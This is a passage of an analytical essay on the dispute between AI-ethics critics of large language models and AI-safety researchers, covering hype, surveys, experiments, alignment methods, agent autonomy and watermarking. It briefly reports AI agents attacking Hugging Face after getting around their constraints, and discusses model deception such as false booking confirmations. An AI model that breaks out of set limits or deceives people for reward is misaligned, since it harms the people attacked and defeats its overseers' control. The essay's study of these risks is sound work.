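In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors replied in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded.

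Bender, Gebru and their co-authors agreed with parts of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. It recommended watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real media, which "Stochastic Parrots" had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that decisions about such systems shouldn't be left to "unelected tech leaders". But they didn't want academics to decide either, since many depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatized by filtering models' output.

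Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell rejected the 2023 AI pause letter's warnings about "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language persuades people that a sentient being produced the text, so they trust it too readily and blame the machine for what its makers did. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They complained that the letter did not address the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate.

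The complaint about responsibility is only partly fair to the letter. The letter's main demand was that developers stop training larger models, which treats them as responsible for what they build. The statement makes a better point about the limits of a pause. A pause would slow companies down but still let them choose the direction of development, which DAIR's authors thought profit had determined so far.

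Evidence can partly settle whether words like "mind" mislead people. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review research on why people treat AI systems as human. They suggest that a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" may reinforce the impression of a speaker without causing it. Fluent conversation may create that impression by itself, even in people who know they are talking to a computer. If so, more careful wording in letters and news stories would help less than the statement implies, and the chatbot's design would matter more.

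### From one letter to a whole movement

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the charge to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that could match or surpass people at most mental tasks. DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their argument that this pursuit has roots in Anglo-American eugenics and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, which favors enhancing people with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited purpose, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

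That recommendation is sensible whatever one thinks of the history, because engineers can't test a system properly without knowing what it is for. The history can't establish whether a system is dangerous, since people with bad motives can be right about a risk. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) includes Gebru and Torres among skeptics who risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are. The differences among these ideas matter to the charge of evading accountability, which may fit a company that talks about safety while resisting rules but doesn't fit Cohen and Hutter, who want regulators to restrict the systems they fear.

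In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's research director, took the argument to general readers. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they call the AI project "more fantasy than reality" and point out that "driverless" taxis usually need help from remote drivers. They also argue that companies use AI against their workers, and discuss the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. According to net.wars' review (2025), they treat "boosters", who promise a benign machine intelligence, and "doomers", who fear a destructive one, as alike because both ignore harms happening now.

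Bender and Hanna would expect people who worry about humanity's future to campaign for lower carbon emissions. Instead, in a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models". The criticism is unfair to the people who signed the pause letter, which asked developers to stop that dash. It is fairer to some companies. OpenAI and DeepMind have both trained ever-larger models, and Bowman noted in 2021 that concern about AI risk was a stated motive for much of the work at both.

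Reviewers disagreed about *The AI Con*. LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) said that the book identified real problems, such as data centers' energy use, but fell short as objective analysis. A review in the *New York Review of Books*, which the book's website quotes with approval, states that language models cannot form mental models of the world. If that claim covers everything a system can learn from predicting sequences, the Othello experiment counts against it. The book went to press in late 2024, before language models made their largest gains in research mathematics.

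### Bowman's charge of underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned that hype can encourage people to deploy systems recklessly where they can do serious damage. He also criticized a well-known paper for its exaggerated claim that a translation system had matched human translators. But he thought that researchers who tried to correct hype often went too far.

One of his cases concerns a reading test that Jia and Liang altered in 2017, using a simple algorithm, in ways that fooled software but not people. The best system they studied fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39 on one altered version and 50 on another. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on the same versions. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

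Slow publication can have the same effect. Bowman randomly sampled ten of a 2021 conference's papers analyzing pretrained models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. A reader who compares the latest successes with failures from an earlier generation may wrongly conclude that the successes are fake.

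Bowman was more favorable to Bender and Koller than to the people who cited them. He found their argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, though not all. But under their definition, even a translation program that had learned a rich internal model of the world from text, and consulted it for every sentence, would be working without meaning. The argument is therefore very little help in predicting how well a system will translate or do any other task that involves only language.

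Other researchers had used Bender and Koller's argument to predict performance anyway. One paper cited it as showing that a model can't learn meaning from form alone, then offered a new training technique as a remedy. But the technique still trained the model only on form, so it could not work if the argument was right. An error like this may come from a researcher's incentive to make existing methods look bad when promoting a new one, rather than from a wish to fight hype.

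His criticism of the 2021 paper is about tests that researchers build from questions a model gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 98% of 10,000 questions correctly, and researchers make a new test from the 200 that the first model missed. The first model scores 0% on the new test. If the second missed 160 of the same questions, it scores 20%. These scores don't show that both models answered 98% of the original questions correctly.

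Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems based on language models. Their evidence included results on data from which researchers had removed "spurious cues". Bowman called this description misleading, because one of the methods used a group of weak models to filter the questions. He conceded in a footnote that this method avoids the most obvious problem, a guaranteed score of zero, but it can still distort scores by any amount. The criticism is correct about that method, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the argument comprehension test that Bender and Koller cite, where researchers balanced out a verbal cue.

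Bowman suggested that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Today, someone who cited GPT-3's 58% on *TruthfulQA* without mentioning the model's age or how the test's makers picked the questions would be underclaiming, even though the number is accurate.

### What underclaiming could cost

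Bowman's first worry was about present harms. A company that uses a system to screen job applicants may see every day that the system does what the company wants. If researchers announce that the system doesn't understand language, the company has little reason to trust them and may ignore their accurate warning that the system discriminates. Bowman added that a system can easily be useful to its operator and harmful to someone else. The argument is plausible, but he gave no example of this happening, and a company that profits from a biased system has other reasons not to listen.

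He also thought that underclaiming would leave people, including governments and researchers, unprepared for more capable systems by leading them to believe that current ones barely work. He expected more capable systems to disrupt education, medicine and law and to make surveillance and misinformation more effective, and he thought they might cause a catastrophe. He wrote that none of the arguments for expecting a catastrophe was conclusive, but that none had been easy to refute.

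But an accurate view of a system's abilities isn't enough. OpenAI had no reason to think its agents were weak, yet its staff let the test continue after seeing warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the parrot image suited early language models but not newer ones, which write out intermediate steps and correct themselves. They add that the image may lead people who know little about these systems to underestimate them, leaving those people more vulnerable to the risks of using them. It might also "dampen the demand for regulation", since few people would see a need to regulate a system they thought of as a parrot.

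Kempt and Lavie give reasons for this worry but cite no data on public opinion. It doesn't apply to the people who coined the phrase, whose 2023 statement dismisses digital minds as imaginary but calls for stricter regulation. The likely effect also depends on the kind of law. Someone who thinks a medical chatbot only parrots web text has good reason to want it tested before patients use it. But she may see no need to limit a model's ability to break into computers, because she doesn't believe it has that ability. The worry is therefore most convincing for laws about dangerous abilities.

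### What language researchers believed in 2022

Each side has sometimes written as if informed people already agreed with it. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, including Bowman, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who met that condition. The percentages leave out people who declined to take a side.

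| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| With enough data and computing power, a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| A model also trained on images or other data could do so | 67% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
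| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% |
| Future NLP research will have a positive effect on the world overall | 87% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% |

Even if the sample had been random, its margin of error would have been about five percentage points, so 51% can't be distinguished from an even split. Americans were also overrepresented, making up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the main professional association. They were more likely than Europeans to agree that a text-only model could understand language (61% against 31%), and adjusting their share to match the membership would lower the 51% to roughly 46%. Many respondents also found the survey through Twitter, and Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined. Even so, neither side could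 fairly call its view the settled opinion of the field.

Respondents also guessed how others would answer. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up would solve practically any important problem, almost three times the share who did. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought the field paid too much attention to scale. This partly supports the 2021 paper's complaint about the race for size, since enthusiasm for scale seemed much more common than it was. But the survey, taken before ChatGPT existed, recorded opinions, and a majority can be wrong about what larger models will do.

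Among women, 46% agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, as did 53% of members of underrepresented minorities, compared with 36% of respondents overall. These answers don't fit the picture of catastrophe as a worry of a few privileged people. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic about later AI systems because earlier ones have harmed them. Some respondents objected to the phrase "AI decisions" because people choose the training data, the design and the use, an objection DAIR's authors would share.

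The survey is also a weak test of Kempt and Lavie's argument. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between answers on different topics, the weakest of which is 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between believing that models could understand language and wanting regulation isn't on the list, so it was at most modest, whether positive or negative. But the respondents were experts, and Kempt and Lavie are concerned about people who know little about the technology.

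### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The charge of distraction can be tested directly, at least in part. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

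Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

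In the second experiment, however, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which makes some chance results likely, and after they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had more people, they found a small increase in the rating that could easily be due to chance. The drop was probably a fluke, though a small effect is still possible.

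These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about discrimination or job losses. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can give every harm a high rating, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. As Freire and colleagues point out, the finding is evidence against an effect on individuals, but it doesn't establish how such warnings affect public agendas, funding and regulation.

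Fears about extinction have reached governments and attracted funding. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the subject came up at the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, while the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Bengio became chair of a working group for a European Commission code of practice in October 2024. Bowman reported in 2021 that a single foundation had given more than $200 million to research on catastrophic risks.

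All this shows influence, but not displacement. The foundation might never have spent that money on studies of biased hiring software. To support the charge, its proponents would need to find a law, a grant program or an investigation that lost time or money because officials turned their attention to extinction risk.

### Ability and benefit

Pirli (2026), in *CBR*, reports that Bender and Hanna define hype as a kind of "aggrandizement". A person can aggrandize a system by exaggerating what it can do, how much good it will do, or both.

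Boosters and doomers may both believe that AI will become extremely capable, but they disagree about whether that is good, and the comparison between them overlooks this. In the 2022 survey, 60% of the researchers who did not expect NLP to benefit the world thought an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 32% of those who did. People who warn of catastrophe may overstate what AI can do, but it makes little sense to accuse them of overselling its benefits. The exception is a company that warns of danger but also sells AI.

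The charge of hype about models' abilities was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. DAIR was reasonable to ask for evidence of "human-competitive intelligence" when chatbots made elementary mistakes. Since then, models have solved research-level mathematics problems and found unknown security flaws, so the word "imaginary" no longer fits their abilities, whether or not they have minds. Some of the earlier claims may still have been hype when people made them, because a forecast can come true even if it was made without good evidence.

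The charge of hype has held up better against claims that the models benefit people. The models that Bean and colleagues tested did very well on medical scenarios by themselves but did not help people choose where to seek care. A company that advertised the models' solo score as proof that its chatbot helps patients would be guilty of hype, even though the score is correct. A critic who replied that the chatbot is only a parrot would be disputing the model's ability, for which the company has good evidence, instead of the unsupported claim that it helps patients.

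## What research did each reading recommend, and what was done?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ends with advice on planning research, very little of which depends on whether models understand language. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to look for alternatives to ever larger models. Many alignment researchers, who saw the same models as imitators of people, worked on the largest models they could get.

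### Planning before building

Bender and colleagues' main proposal is that developers budget for documenting training text from the start, and collect only as much as that budget covers. They warn of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is undocumented and has grown too large to document afterwards. They want the documentation to record how and why developers chose the text, which uses the model suits, and who might suffer from its mistakes.

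How strict this rule is depends on what counts as documented. Google's Switch-C was trained on 745 gigabytes of text, or about 124 billion words at six characters a word. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read it all. Developers could examine a random sample instead. With 1,000 pages, they could estimate the share of a type of text that makes up 5% of the collection to within about 1.4 percentage points. But they would almost certainly miss something that appears on one page in 100,000, such as a list of home addresses that a model might memorize. Sampling can therefore show whose views dominate a dataset, but it is a poor way to find personal data.

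Bender and colleagues also recommend that researchers work out how much energy and money a project will take before they commit to it. They cite an estimate that searching through network designs to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost about $150,000 in computing. A paper that reports only the higher score leaves that cost out. They add that a widely used system may consume far more energy answering users than in training, so a model that takes a lot of energy to train but little to run can be the better choice.

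Another recommendation is the "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. A team planning the medical assistant described earlier might imagine that patients with brain bleeds had stayed at home. Possible causes could include the web replies that recommend rest, or patients leaving out a symptom. Bender and colleagues want this done early because people become less willing to change a plan once they are committed to it.

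"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also recommends value sensitive design, a set of methods for finding out what matters to the people a system will affect, including those who never use it. This is harder with a general-purpose model, because its developers can't foresee all its uses, but the paper argues that thinking about the likely ones still reveals some of the risks.

Finally, Bender and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into raising test scores and more into finding out how models achieve them. The studies of Othello-GPT and of taxi routes in Manhattan are examples of this kind of work. The advice has proved useful both to people who reject the parrot description and to people who accept it.

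### The case for working on large models

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, explained why a group at Anthropic chose to study large language models. They called an AI system aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Earlier alignment research had mostly been theoretical or had dealt with specialized systems. They thought this was understandable when there were no capable general-purpose systems to study, but that language models now filled that gap.

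For the experiment, two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. They put these before each request so that the model would continue as the assistant. They tried this on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

On about 200 pairs of better and worse answers, the conversations helped larger models choose the better answer. This was true even for questions about harm, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. On programming tests, small models did worse with the conversations than without them, while the two largest did better. The strongest reason the paper gives for working on large models is that researchers who had only small ones might have concluded that the method made models less useful.

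Askell and colleagues also measured toxicity, using 1,000 opening passages, half of them already toxic. Without the conversations, larger models wrote more toxic continuations, as the 2021 critics of large models would have expected. With them, toxicity fell as the models grew. However, this version also included a request to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the conversations. Software scored the results, and Bender and colleagues had warned that such software can rate a sentence as more toxic just because it names a marginalized group.

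A long prompt takes up space and computing power each time, so the researchers also trained models to behave as if the conversations were there. They lowered the KL divergence

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where *C* is the set of conversations, *X* is other text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ is the model in training. The new model learns to imitate the old one as it behaves after reading the conversations. Its demonstrator is therefore a language model playing a character that two researchers made up, which is a long way from the trusted person Christiano had in mind.

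Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, but people's writing about themselves is a poor guide to what a model can do. A model that copies the manner of an honest expert may imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

They therefore compared imitation with preference modelling, in which a model learns to give the better of two answers a higher score. Preference models did much better than imitators on tasks where answers can be ranked by degrees of quality, such as writing summaries. The two differed little on tasks where an answer was simply right or wrong, such as writing code that passes or fails its tests. These results gave developers a reason to go beyond imitation, and the researchers took them as a good sign for reinforcement learning, which can use preference scores as rewards.

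Askell and colleagues answer the charge that alignment distracts from present problems by saying that a helpful, honest and harmless model would also do less damage to society now. If researchers kept failing to build one, they add, that would be a reason to scale up more cautiously. They also admit that their methods could be used for censorship just as well, and that companies might treat progress on alignment as an excuse to be careless.

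The workers who compared the models' answers were all in the United States and had only simple instructions. They barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the one four times its size. Bender and colleagues' question about whose views enter the training text applies equally to the people whose preferences become rewards.

Training the largest model took about 4,000 times as much computation as training the smallest. Nobody could have seen the trend without using that much computation, but that doesn't justify training every later model. Once a company has trained a large model, other researchers can study it without training another.

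### Two attempts to combine the concerns

Researchers at DeepMind took up both sets of concerns in 2021. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) challenged the idea, common in earlier safety research, that a system that only produces text could do little serious harm. In one trial as a medical chatbot, GPT-3 told a patient who asked about suicide to go ahead.

Kenton and colleagues traced such behavior to misspecification, a gap between what designers intend and what they build. Web text is misspecified training data because it contains biases and errors that the designers don't want and haven't been able to check for. A badly chosen reward is also misspecified. Kenton and colleagues cited the parrot paper, called their own work complementary to it, and treated the unexamined text it criticized as one case of a wider engineering problem.

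This definition leaves out part of the complaint. The filter that removed every page containing the word "twink" may have done exactly what its designers intended. If so, nothing went wrong by this definition, even though gay men lost a say in how models describe them. Kenton and colleagues do ask whose wishes a system should follow, but they concentrate on mistakes in carrying out those wishes.

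Their definition of deception is more useful to both sides because it requires no intent. A model has deceived a person if the person took its output as a sign that something was true when it wasn't, and acted on it in a way that raised the model's reward or lowered its loss. The false booking confirmations described earlier fit this definition. A false statement that brings the model no such benefit counts only as an error, however much harm it does.

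Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, drawing on AI ethics, AI safety and several other fields. They grouped the risks into six areas: discrimination, information leaks, misinformation, malicious use, harms from humanlike conversation, and the effects of automation, unequal access and energy use. They marked risks as already observed or only anticipated.

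They used the parrot paper mainly for its social criticism. Citing it, they argued that a language model can't be neutral because it reproduces the norms in its text. For example, a model asked what a family is may describe a married man and woman with children, leaving out other families. They attributed this to the model reflecting human language *accurately*, so their argument doesn't depend on the claim that models lack meaning. They added that always choosing the most likely word can entrench the most common view, as it did with the ten writers.

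Weidinger and colleagues mostly set aside the environmental harm of training, one of the parrot paper's main objections. They also excluded risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away. Their list could combine the two sides' concerns more easily partly because it left out some of the most disputed ones.

### Documentation and size since 2021

Developers did document some training text, but usually after collecting it. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Dodge and others that identified the most common sources in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, the web text used to train Switch-C. So researchers can learn a good deal about even a very large dataset after it is collected, if they have access to it. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle there than the dataset's size.

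Askell and colleagues did describe their training data. About 220 billion tokens came from a heavily filtered crawl of the web, 128 billion from "internet books", and smaller amounts from sources such as Wikipedia, patents and movie scripts. They disclosed more than many companies do, but not who wrote the text or what the filter removed.

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Even full compliance would fall short of the 2021 proposal by Bender and colleagues, who wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. Under the Act, a developer can collect as much text as it likes and write the summary afterward, and the summary can list the main sources without showing whose views dominate them.

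Developers kept training on more text. At about four characters a token, Switch-C's 745 gigabytes of training text come to a little under 200 billion tokens. Anthropic trained its 2021 models on 400 billion, and training sets now often run to trillions. These figures don't show whether developers now train more efficiently, or whether training sets would have grown even faster without "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots".

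### Do the two groups work together?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences (2020–2025) for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

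They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. In 83.1% of these collaborations, both authors were on the same side. If two groups of equal size had mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. They also shuffled the labels among the authors and found that chance was very unlikely to produce such a high figure.

But 51% of these authors were "mixed", meaning that their papers matched terms from both lists. The study also reports separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), and the three percentages are consistent if the calculation uses only two groups. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to a side. Either way, the 83.1% figure doesn't show that about half of the regular authors have written on both subjects, at least by this measure. A few matching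 words are enough to count an author as mixed, so some of them may have little interest in the other side.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the groups as fragile. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two sides. But the figure was 86.4% even with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the whole network's dependence on a few prolific people. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is better evidence of a gap.

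The study counts co-authors, so it can't detect people who read each other's work without writing together, as when Kenton and colleagues drew on the parrot paper. People also don't always read carefully. Roytburg and Miller themselves cite the parrot paper for a critique of longtermism, a subject it does not discuss.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the groups stay apart partly because of the charge of distraction, and partly because engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. That complaint doesn't apply to much of the advice from 2021, since a budget for documentation is easy to specify. To bring the groups together, Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks, and tests that require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups fairly. They also suggest that people checking models for bias use the tools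 alignment researchers developed to study models' internals.

### Keeping people in control

Margaret Mitchell, one of the parrot paper's authors, has since taken up a problem that alignment researchers know well. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels of autonomy:

| Type of system | What the model decides |
|---|---|
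| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to continue or stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over control. At the first four levels, developers control the code a model can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. A system that writes and runs its own code may cause security breaches that nobody foresaw. Steps that look safe one at a time may also combine into something harmful. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to instrumental convergence, the idea in alignment research that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as money or computing power.

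Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, which seems inconsistent with their own finding that more autonomous systems could be more helpful. Their definition also needs care, because a coding assistant that writes a small program and tests it in a sealed environment creates and runs new code, but few people would call it dangerous. Elsewhere they limit their objection to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", so whether it applies depends largely on how well those constraints hold.

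Seventeen months later, OpenAI's constraints failed, and its agents attacked Hugging Face, where all four of this paper's authors worked when they wrote it. The attack supports their warning that agents may get around the limits people set.

Cohen and Hutter also want to restrict powerful agents, but they worry most about what a system that plans far ahead learns from rewards. Mitchell and colleagues object to people giving up control, however the system learned. Neither argument requires the agent to have a mind, so Mitchell's position is consistent with having signed the 2023 statement that rejected talk of "powerful digital minds".

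### Choosing text and marking it

Both sides have reasons to select training text more carefully. The same team could add both writing by people the web leaves out and stories about well-behaved AI systems, like those Tice and colleagues tested. But each change needs its own tests, since a model that behaves well as an AI assistant may still describe some groups of people badly.

Good training text may also be hard to find. Weidinger and colleagues describe Amazon's attempt to build a system that rated job applicants. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon changed how it treated such words, but the system still favored men because it had learned from the company's past hiring. There were too few records of successful female applicants to retrain it, and Amazon gave up the project.

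Marking machine-generated text would also address a concern from each reading. Bender and colleagues asked whether developers could build models whose output carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Readers could then learn that no person had written a text. Developers could also keep such text out of later training sets. Kenton and colleagues warned that training on it might make new models more confident in old models' mistakes.

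One kind of watermark works at the point where software chooses each token. A secret key marks half of the vocabulary as favored, the choice of tokens changing as the text goes on, and the software slightly raises the favored tokens' probabilities. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 will be favored by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200\times0.5\times0.5}\approx 7$$

If a passage has 130, someone with the key can be fairly sure the model wrote it, because fewer than one passage in 50,000 would have that many by chance.

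Watermarking works badly on short or predictable texts. After "The capital of France is", there is hardly any choice of next token, so there is little room to hide a pattern. Rewriting a passage can remove the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. A propagandist would probably do so, which makes watermarks more useful for keeping ordinary chatbot output out of training sets than for exposing people who want to deceive.
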